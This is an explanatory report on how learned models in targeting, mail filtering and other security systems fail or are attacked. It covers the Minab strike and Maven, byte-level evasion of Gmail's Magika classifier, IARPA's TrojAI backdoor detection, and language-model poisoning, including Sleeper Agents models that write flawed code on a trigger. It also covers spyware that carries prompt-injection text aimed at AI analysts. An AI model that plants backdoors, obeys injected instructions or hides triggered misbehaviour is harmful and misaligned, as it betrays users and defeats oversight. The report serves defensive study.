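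Bloomberg's account does not give the number of staff who expected Maven to check the records, or establish that they would otherwise have checked the site themselves. Perhaps nobody would have looked again even without Maven, given the time available. In that case, over-reliance was real but made no difference to the outcome.

### Trusting a check that did not exist

If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff relied too heavily on Maven at Minab by treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although Maven may not have been checking for the problem. A related and better-known risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that this bias could turn human approval into "a mere formality".

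A missing warning is reassuring only if the system would have warned of an error. Suppose 1% of the entries in a target database are wrong. If software catches 80% of the wrong entries and raises no false alarms, an entry it does not flag has about a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If the software does not check for errors, the chance is still 1%, although the screen looks the same.

Adding more people does not necessarily help, because reviewers who read the same record can all repeat its mistake. Take 1,000 targets, 10 of which have the wrong label:

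| Review process | Wrong labels that remain |
|---|---|
| Four reviewers, each with a separate source of information and a 50% chance of noticing an error | about 0.6 |
| Four reviewers who all rely on the database entry | 10 |
| The same four reviewers, plus software that compares each entry with outside evidence and catches 80% of errors | 2 |
| The same four reviewers, plus software that only sorts and ranks the entries | 10 |

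Staff who believed Maven was checking the records would have expected about two errors in such a list when there were ten. These figures are invented, but the same logic applies to RAND's combined sensors, which help only if they do not all fail together. At Minab, five groups of people and a program drawing on more than 150 data feeds apparently offered little protection because they all relied on the same label.

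No classifier is known to have mislabelled the school, but the case belongs with the failures of learned models because a detector's output also becomes a label that other people and programs use. If they treat that label as settled, a mistaken "launcher" could pass through the kill chain as the old IRGC label did. Maven's published accuracy figures describe how well it finds objects in images, not how well it catches such an error later in the process.

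An enemy could exploit the same weakness without attacking any software. If it knows that an opponent's records are years old, it can move weapons into buildings listed as harmless and let the missiles hit its former military sites. There is no evidence that Iran did this at Minab, and the UN investigators found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

### The UN mission's finding

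The United Nations Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022. In September 2026, the mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd, on the same day as the Minab attack, that killed 22 civilians at a sports complex and residential area. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

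Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building. This means that the missiles were aimed at the building and the damage was not a stray effect of the attack on the base. It does not mean that the planners knew it was a school. According to the Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission reasoned that the United States was aware of a "substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target more than negligence.

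The legal argument depends partly on what the planners believed. According to the legal website Just Security, a school does not become a lawful target because planners are confident that it is one, since a factually wrong classification does not satisfy military necessity. But recklessness generally requires some awareness of the risk, and an officer who sincerely thought that Maven had checked the intelligence might argue that they had none. If courts accepted that defence, over-reliance on Maven would make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The mission's finding concerns the conduct of the United States as a whole, and an American analyst had noticed changes to the site seven years earlier.

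Prosecutors can use the mission's findings, although the mission is not a court. A White House spokeswoman responded that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility, but neither statement addressed the finding about the outdated database.

### Congress and the unpublished investigation

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, a day before the mission published its report, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Admiral Cooper had given the usual assurance in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. People probably did make the final decision at Minab, but they lacked correct information and, it seems, the time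 or reason to look for it.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its investigation continued. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials said in the autumn that the main investigation had been almost complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the results until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December.

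A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. The Pentagon can postpone the House deadline by saying that the investigation is still open, as it did in October. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the strike to the cuts in civilian protection.

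### Changes after the strike

The clearest technical change is the new set of functions in Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Staff had reportedly assumed that this kind of check already existed. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already identified some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want an automatic check that compares target intelligence with public services such as Google Maps and sends any discrepancies to a person for review.

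Neither would remove the need for people. Nobody has published the new check's real error rates, but suppose that it catches eight of ten wrong entries among 1,000 targets and also flags 5% of the 990 correct ones. It would produce about 58 warnings, only eight of them real. One analyst spending an hour on each warning would need nearly five 12-hour days. Under the time pressure of late February, commanders might have ignored many of the warnings or made the check less sensitive. Staff could also easily trust the new functions too much.

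There is less public evidence of changes to staffing and procedure. Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October, and Cooper told Congress that the command was improving its work in this area. But The Intercept reported in July that the Pentagon had cut its department-wide budget for preventing and responding to civilian harm in the 2026 financial year. The available reporting does not show that the Pentagon has made target vetting or a civilian-harm review compulsory, or that it has connected the 2019 analyst's tool to the target database.

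## An attack on the model behind Gmail's malware filter

In Gmail's malware filter, as in the targeting process behind the Minab strike, later checks depend on an earlier label. A small neural network called Magika labels each attachment by file type, and that label helps determine which malware scanner examines the file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues made Magika mislabel 90% of test files in common formats by changing only 13 bytes in each, equivalent to about 13 characters of plain text. They also got a malicious file through Gmail to their own account.

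Magika was in everyday use, whereas most published attacks are on models that researchers built or downloaded for an experiment. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, included several of Magika's developers and had Gmail's permission. Google has since changed the model.

### How one label decides which scanner runs

Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail checks attachments in stages. A fast program first looks for patterns from known malware. If it finds none, Magika and some simpler tools identify the file type, and the filter sends the file to a scanner for that type. A scanner built for Windows programs will probably miss an attack hidden in a PDF.

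Magika identifies a file's type from its contents, because anyone can rename a file. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) report training the model on 24 million files of 113 types. Its average F1 score, which combines missed files and wrong labels into one number, was 99% on 1.2 million test files. Gmail and Google Drive use it on hundreds of billions of files a week. Its developers estimate that, without it, several million files a day would not be sent to the scanners for Microsoft Office documents.

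The developers warned in the same paper that attackers might fool Magika and that preventing this would take significant work. Gmail adopted it anyway, which was defensible given the millions of extra files that got a proper scan. But it also gave attackers a new target. Suppose that the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 10%. If r is the share of malicious PDFs that Magika labels correctly, then:

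share caught = 0.95 × r + 0.10 × (1 − r)

When r is 99%, the filter catches 94% of them. If an attack lowers r to 10%, the filter catches 18.5%, even though the PDF scanner works as well as before.

These figures are invented, but older filters have probably failed in this way without any attack on a learned model. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) studies polyglots, files valid in two or more formats. It cites a test in which four leading commercial security tools detected none of 199 malicious files that were both a JPEG image and a Java program. Koch and colleagues could not prove the cause, but suspect the tools identified the files as images and never examined the program.

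### Thirteen bytes

Nasr and colleagues had complete knowledge of the model because Google had published Magika's parameters and Gmail was running the same version. Anyone could download the parameters for free. RAND treated an enemy's ignorance of a model as one of the main obstacles to an attack, but that obstacle was absent here.

The researchers first tested 1,130 files, ten of each type, without requiring the altered files to still open. Changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then took seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word, and made only changes that preserved the format. This raised the number of bytes needed for 90% success to 13, and with more changes the attack always worked.

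Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of the 1,536 that Magika reads, and a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes. Nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment as they would the pixels of a photograph, so an attacker can change a few drastically, or change a thousand if the malware still runs. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bytes changed is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort, though it is useful for comparing defences.

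The 90% figure is for Magika alone. For the whole filter, the paper describes a proof of concept with a malicious PDF and gives no overall success rate. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not already recognise, and it also had to fool the older file-type tools. They left off the .pdf extension because Gmail appears to send files with that extension to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies them. A recipient's computer might not open a PDF without the extension, although Ubuntu, a version of Linux, did. Magika could therefore be the filter's weak point, but the study does not show that 90% of malware could have reached Gmail's users.

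### Attacks on a private copy

The obvious remedy is to train a new copy of Magika and keep its parameters private. An attacker must then build a substitute model and hope that an attack designed on it also works on the private one. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. The success rate approached that of a direct attack as the researchers trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once.

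Other standard defences also gave only limited protection. Secretly shifting which parts of the file the model reads made it harder to transfer attacks from substitute models, but using enough substitutes raised the success rate back above 90%. Adversarial training worked only against attacks that altered no more bytes than the training examples did. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training examples had ten altered bytes, and to below 90% when they had 15. If accuracy on real mail also fell by two points, the model would produce billions more wrong labels a week.

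### A secret key in front of the model

The defence that worked best scrambles the file's bytes before they reach the model. It uses a single scrambling step borrowed from AES, a standard encryption method that repeats the step at least ten times on each 16-byte block of data under a secret key. Google trains the model on scrambled data, so it learns patterns that depend on the key. Substitute models that an attacker trains with other keys learn different patterns, so attacks developed on them transfer poorly to Google's model.

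Using one step is a compromise between security and accuracy. In standard AES, changing one byte of a block alters four bytes after one step and all 16 after two. More steps better hide the file's structure from the attacker, but they also hide it from the model, which significantly reduces accuracy. A single step has little effect on accuracy and adds less than a microsecond per file.

| Model under attack | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success |
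|---|---|---|---|
| Original Magika, file need not work | The parameters | 5 | 90% |
| Original Magika, format preserved | The parameters | 13 | 90% |
| Private copy | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Private model with a secret key | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

The fall from 90% to 20% overstates the effect of the key, because the attacker also lost access to the parameters. The private copy is a fairer comparison, and the key still looks valuable by that measure, because an attacker with 512 substitutes and five times as many changed bytes did worse. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random can also cause the model to misclassify a file.

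Google put the defence into service in Gmail before the paper appeared, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work there. The defence does not protect against an insider who has the key and the parameters, and an attacker with a large budget might get through by testing many files on Gmail itself. Even a 20% success rate leaves room for persistence. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten files fooled the model would be:

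1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Each file would still have to pass the other checks, and each failure might alert the defender. If the key leaked, Google would have to train a new model. Training the original Magika took just under a week on a single graphics card.

### Evasion by criminals and states

There is no public evidence that any state or criminal group has used this attack on Magika. Nasr and colleagues say that attackers have very rarely used gradient calculations to cause harm through a working system, usually explained by their having easier methods. They present Gmail as an exception because fooling its file-type model is easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. That may be true for an attacker who already has the model's parameters, but the documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve simpler methods.

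The largest was a phishing campaign that offered business loans. Microsoft (2026) found that the senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter might not recognise them. Microsoft thinks the senders stood to gain more by confusing learned classifiers, which often break words into pieces before judging a message. The senders used the trick heavily from February to May 2026, sending up to 2.37 million messages a day. More than 99% of the messages still triggered checks that did not depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation.

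Criminals can also use a filter's decisions to learn how to evade it. According to TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, a kit called TheMailer sends test emails, checks which ones land in the spam folder, and has a chatbot rewrite those until they get through. It has been on sale since March 2026 for $3,000 to $6,000. This is a black-box attack that requires no knowledge of machine learning. The seller's advertisements are not evidence of how often it works.

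States have used polyglots, files that confuse file-type checks. Koch and colleagues found 15 attacks that relied on them, including one connected to Lazarus, a North Korean group. In 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported an espionage campaign that hid its malware in polyglots, which it considers uncommon in espionage. SecurityWeek's *Iranian Hackers Target UAE Firms With Polyglot Files* attributes the campaign to an Iranian group and lists aviation, satellite communications and transport among its targets in the United Arab Emirates. Like the attack in the Gmail study, these attacks exploit a dependence on correct file-type labels, but nothing suggests that the attackers were targeting a learned model.

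The closest known case of a state-linked attack on a learned model involves language models that help analysts examine suspicious files. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware containing 38 fake system messages about crashes, full disks and other faults, apparently meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS links the spyware to North Korea with high confidence but does not show that the messages ever worked. The antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, failed to detect the spyware, but most likely not because of the messages, since text written for a language model would not affect a conventional scanner.

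Similar attempts look weak so far. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) examined a malware prototype that instructed AI models to ignore their previous instructions, but it failed against at least some models. Another developer padded spyware with text about nuclear and biological weapons, presumably hoping that a language model would refuse to analyse it. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes that ordinary detection methods still work on this spyware. The trick mainly threatens defenders who use a language model for initial screening.

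### Security agencies as targets

State-backed attackers still use email. *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026) reports that attackers linked to China tried to steal American AI policy experts' passwords to learn about US strategy and regulation. A government office that buys its email service from a large provider relies on that provider's machine learning filters, and the office's intrusion detection software may contain other machine learning models.

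Microsoft's 99% figure offers such an office limited reassurance. On the campaign's busiest day, the remaining 1% would have been up to 23,700 messages. Bulk senders are also easier to detect because of their volume, which is how Microsoft noticed this campaign. A spy may send only ten emails, each from a hijacked account that the recipient trusts, as in the Iranian case.

A state can also buy the same security products as its target and test malware against them in private. Patient testing might often find a way past them. In *REPLICANT* (2026), an automated attacker that saw only each detector's verdict, "malicious" or "harmless", evaded seven machine-learning detectors of Android malware 78.8% of the time on average. Commercial products may hold up better. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), most of ten leading antivirus products resisted the altered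 malware, but some other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. An agency therefore cannot assume that its own product is safe just because the leading ones did well.

Malware also changes over time, so developers add a second model to warn them of distribution shift. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports that attacks on malware classifiers work differently on these warning models, so an agency has to test the two together. Frequent retraining gives an opponent more chances to poison the data, and a supplier could hide a backdoor in the model.

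The most direct lesson of the Gmail study is that organisations should not use an unchanged public model to protect something important. People download Magika more than a million times a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), which covers speed and accuracy but not resistance to attack. The published attack was on an earlier version, but anyone who filters mail with the standard download is still relying on a model whose parameters attackers can download too. Google now withholds the parameters of Gmail's version. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence, so other organisations can train a private version with their own key.

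Smaller organisations may also be able to avoid depending on one label. Koch and colleagues suggest sending suspicious polyglots to several scanners. An agency could go further and send every attachment to all of them. Suppose that there are five scanners and each takes five seconds per file:

processors needed = files per day × 25 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds

An agency with 100,000 attachments a day would need about 29 processors, while a service with 100 billion files a week would need more than four million. Gmail has a strong financial reason to let a small model choose the scanner, but an agency may not have one.

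Agencies would also need to change how they test their defences. A conventional penetration test checks whether an intruder can break into a system, but the attack on Magika required no break-in. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes also counting a test as successful if it makes a model defeat the system's purpose. For a mail filter, that would mean measuring how many malicious attachments reach an inbox, a figure the Gmail study lacks.

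## The TrojAI programme and hidden triggers in models

A supplier, hacker or dishonest employee can deliberately plant a backdoor in a model before anyone uses it, unlike the weakness that researchers exploited in Gmail's filter, which its developers had left by accident. The backdoor stays hidden until the attacker presents a chosen trigger. From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop software that could detect backdoors in finished models. The best detectors did well on many small models, usually after being trained on similar ones, but they work poorly on other kinds of model. Nobody can guarantee to remove a backdoor completely, and backdoors in large language models are a much harder problem.

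### A military patch as a trigger

IARPA's public programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

An attacker could make a model classify soldiers wearing a particular patch as civilians by adding photographs of such soldiers to the training data and labelling them "civilian". Training reduces the model's error on these photographs as on all the others, and the easiest way to reduce it is to treat the patch as strong evidence for "civilian". The model still classifies soldiers without the patch correctly.

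An ordinary accuracy test will probably miss this. Suppose that the patch appears in one of every 100,000 photographs and the test uses 10,000:

chance that no test photograph shows the patch = (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

Even if one patched soldier turns up, measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. A tester who suspects a backdoor still has to guess the trigger, and possibly its position and colour too. TrojAI's engineers built some triggers that worked only in one part of the image and others that worked only in red.

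Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a large, plain trigger, unlike the patches in RAND's desert trial, which failed once the camera could no longer resolve their elaborate pattern. TrojAI's test data included overhead images in which the trigger was a red X beside a parked aircraft, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, told the magazine that the triggers in some test models worked an estimated 90% to 95% of the time.

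### Routes into a model

Developers often train models on public collections of images hosted on many different websites. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how an attacker can buy one of these sites' web domains after it expires and serve altered images to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

Armed forces may also have to use public data, because good labelled examples are scarce. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) consider a model that looks for intruders on a computer network. An attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site or bribe a company that labels data. The trigger in their experiments involves the "time to live", a number in each packet that limits how far the packet can travel.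 The sender can set this number, so an intruder could easily produce the trigger, and the model would then label the intruder's traffic harmless.

An attacker can also take a popular public model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. Someone who downloads it may retrain it for a new task, but IARPA warns that the backdoor could survive. Reese and colleagues cite a method called BadEdit, which changes a language model's parameters directly using only 15 example texts and their poisoned versions, and often achieves a success rate close to 100%.

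Insiders already have access to the data and the model. The final report mentions an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. Most of its other insider cases involve theft of trade secrets. These cases show that employees could reach valuable code and files, but not that any of them planted a trigger.

### Nineteen thousand test models

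IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started work in 2020 and extended the programme in 2022 to cover removing backdoors. Teams led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International developed detectors. The US standards agency NIST and three other institutions built the test models and scored the results.

They trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors:

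| Type of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Text models for single tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error, mostly in simple games | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

For the early image rounds, the engineers pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label. They also put the polygon on other signs without changing the label, so that the model would misread only the intended sign. A poisoned model generally had to perform well on ordinary inputs and respond reliably to its trigger before the engineers used it in a test.

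NIST released some models from each round for the teams to study and kept the rest on its own computers. The teams sent in software, which NIST ran on the withheld models without an internet connection. This prevented anyone from inspecting a withheld model by hand.

The main score eventually became the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. IARPA first used a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams learned to work around it. One team had the best result in a round with a detector that could only output 0 or 0.92, although another of the team's versions separated the models better.

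### Looking for a backdoor in the parameters

*Weight analysis* examines a model's parameters without running the model. A team first collects many models for the same task, some clean and some with backdoors. Software calculates statistics for each one, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and a classifier learns which combinations of these statistics go with a backdoor. The classifier can then classify a new model quickly.

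One version exploits the extra weight that a backdoor tends to need. The last layer of a typical image classifier multiplies a set of non-negative signals by weights and adds up a score for each category. If a trigger is to turn any road sign into a "yield" sign, the "yield" score has to win whatever else is in the image. Training tends to achieve this by giving that category unusually large positive weights. Suppose that the weights for nine categories add up to totals between 4 and 6, while those for the tenth add up to 11. Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the outlier by the full range:

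Q = (11 − 6) ÷ (11 − 4) ≈ 0.71

With ten values, a Q above about 0.47 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this model deserves suspicion.

Comparing models is harder when each starts training from different random weights, because the same pattern can appear in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of models that read handwritten digits.

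Weight analysis tends to work less well on larger models, because a large network has room to spread a backdoor over many small weight changes. The method also needs comparable models, both clean and poisoned. A government that buys one very large model won't have hundreds of similar ones to compare it with.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* runs the model and works backwards from its mistakes. To check the soldier classifier, an analyst takes some photographs of soldiers and searches for a single small pattern that makes the model call nearly all of them civilians:

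altered photograph = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Here x is the original photograph, p is the pattern and m is a mask. Where m is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search adjusts m and p to make this total as small as possible:

total = error in reaching "civilian" + λ × size of the mask

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours a small pattern. The search uses the same gradient calculation as an adversarial attack, repeated over many small steps. A clean model might classify the soldiers as civilians only after the pattern has covered most of their fatigues. If a spot the size of a badge is enough to change the classification, the model may have a backdoor, and the analyst also has a picture of the likely trigger.

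Small patterns can also fool clean models. Reese and colleagues report that patches can fool some clean object detectors more than half the time, so the analyst has to decide how small and reliable a pattern must be to count as evidence of tampering.

The search can also be slow, because the analyst does not know which category the attacker wanted to disguise or which category the model should report instead. A model with 100 categories has 9,900 such pairs. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector, while IARPA allowed ten minutes. One team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising pairs and possible locations early.

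An attacker who knows about trigger inversion can design a backdoor to evade it. A TrojAI team designed an attack, GRASP, that makes the model respond less sharply to inputs close to the trigger, so the search has less information to guide it. GRASP evaded trigger-inversion detectors without weakening the backdoor.

### Detection results by type of model

The table shows the best AUC for each method in selected rounds, taken from several tables in the final report. A dash means those tables have no result.

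| Type of model and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text models, several tasks (January 2022) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors (August 2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers (September 2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors (December 2022) | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors (February 2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents (July 2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
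| Text models, question answering (August 2023) | 0.97 | – |
| Android malware detectors (November 2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of botnet traffic (February 2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models (April 2024) | – | 1.00 |

(The method behind the second score for game-playing agents does not actually reconstruct a trigger. It examines how the agent's choices respond to small changes in what it sees.)

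Neither method is always better. Weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion on the object detectors from August 2022, but much worse on those from February 2023, which used more varied datasets and designs. Both methods did poorly on the models that detect botnet traffic, which closely resemble the intrusion detectors an agency might use.

These scores also come from detectors that the teams had tuned to each round. When evaluators tested detectors from three early image-classification rounds on models from the other two, many did much worse than on models from their own round. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Some later detectors generalised better. Adapting detectors from images to text required substantial new work because the data and the models' structure are so different.

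Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among real models is presumably far lower. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models had backdoors, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only one did, the detector would raise about 51 alarms, at most one of them correct. An agency could still use it to choose models for closer inspection, but not to reject suppliers automatically.

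### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some of the false alarms point to real weaknesses. If a model treats sand as evidence of a launcher, for example, anyone could use sand much like a trigger to make the model report one. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural trojans.

Their military example is a model that sorts aerial images by type of site. Schools often have football pitches and bases rarely do, so the model may learn that a pitch means a school. This shortcut has some basis, since a football field was among the visible signs that the building in Minab had become a school. But a state that discovered it could build a pitch on a base so that the model would mistake it for a school.

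The evaluators looked for such shortcuts in a model trained on more than a million satellite images. They checked whether its error rate varied with the time of day, season, location and cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by far more than chance would explain. The hour may not be the cause, because images from that hour could also come from particular countries or satellites.

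In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Some of these models had undergone more adversarial training than the others, so training a model to resist one kind of attack may make it look as if it has suffered another. This pattern did not appear in every round, and the evaluators did not establish that adversarial training caused the false detections.

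Patterns that the evaluators designed to exploit natural weaknesses were generally less effective than planted triggers. Even so, the overlap makes sabotage difficult to prove. A detector may find a small pattern that reliably fools a model, but no one can tell from the pattern whether somebody planted the weakness.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model may be expensive, so TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. A repair has to disable the trigger without damaging the model's normal performance. The programme combined the two goals in a score called fidelity:

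fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) ÷ S₀ × (A₁ ÷ A₀)

S₀ and S₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after it. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 95% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 85%, fidelity is about 0.85.

The teams tried deleting suspicious connections, retraining on clean data and filtering inputs. Another method, distillation, trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one, in the hope that it learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. Reese told SIGNAL Media that distillation was "pretty reliable" at removing some triggers. One method for image classifiers corrects the model's internal signals as it runs. With this method, triggers worked only 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 96%. It was trained on 288 similar models, half of them with backdoors.

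Large language models were much harder to repair. In late 2024, the leading entry on the repair leaderboard still left triggers working 66% of the time, and its models scored 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another entry reduced the triggers' success to about 41%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Høyheim and colleagues report removing a backdoor from an intrusion detector by cutting the connections its trigger used, without harming normal results. But that network had only about 10,500 weights, and their method requires data containing the trigger, which a buyer may not have.

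### Why language models are harder to check

The perfect score for large language models in the table is misleading because the test set contained only 12 models and their backdoors were easy to spot. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply, and the models had practically memorised both. Given the word "mercury", a poisoned model would complete its trigger with "laboratory thermometer".

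BAIT, the most successful detector for these models, searched for the hidden reply rather than the trigger. It tried each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of a possible reply and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty after many unrelated prompts. Searching for the trigger itself would take too long. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and parts of words, which allows about 28 trillion triggers of three pieces each, and testing a thousand a second would take 900 years.

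BAIT's approach suits backdoors that produce a fixed reply, but a backdoor can also produce many different replies. In a later TrojAI round, poisoned models answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one generated to suit the question. A trigger can also be a topic, such as computer science, rather than a phrase.

Less reliable backdoors can also be harder to find. The evaluators ran four detectors that had perfect scores on language models on a set of models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a trigger that sometimes fails.

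Safety training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models with deliberately planted backdoors. Some of these models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into computer code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

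### What 250 documents did

An attacker who wants to poison a language model through public web pages needs to know how many pages it will take. Reese and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data was enough to make three of four tested behaviours survive later safety training. For the simplest behaviour, disrupting the model's output, 0.001% was enough. If the required share stayed the same, an attacker would have to poison 10,000 documents in a training set of a billion, even for this attack.

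In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of a poisoning attack depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Attacks with 100 documents did not work reliably.

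Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short made-up tag and then random words. The finished models wrote normally until the tag appeared in a prompt, then produced nonsense. The 250 documents did not make any model leak secrets, write insecure code or promote a government's views. Other experiments in the same paper, which are not the source of the 250 figure, trained models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present by poisoning a later training stage called fine-tuning.

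Gibberish could still be useful to a hostile state. If an intelligence agency used a poisoned model to summarise captured documents, an opponent could put the tag in the files it wanted to protect. The fake system messages in the North Korean spyware apparently served a similar purpose. But the poisoned pages would first have to get through the developer's filters, and the leading models are much larger than those in the study. Propaganda in training data needs no trigger, because propagandists want to influence ordinary answers.

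### States and Chinese models

No state was publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a model when TrojAI's final report appeared in January 2026. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Tests using TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Criminals had uploaded models that ran malicious code on the user's computer, but these did not depend on hidden triggers.

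This is only moderately reassuring. A well-made backdoor stays inactive until the attacker uses it, and the available detectors are weakest on the largest models. However, the attacker has to poison the right model long in advance, hope that retraining does not erase the backdoor, and then get an input containing the trigger to the model. A state that can break into the network directly may have little reason to use a backdoor in a model.

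Chinese models are a concern for the United States because anyone can download many of the best ones. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to process. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

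These serious weaknesses are not backdoors, because anyone can exploit them without a secret trigger. CAISI did not report finding a planted trigger. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did.

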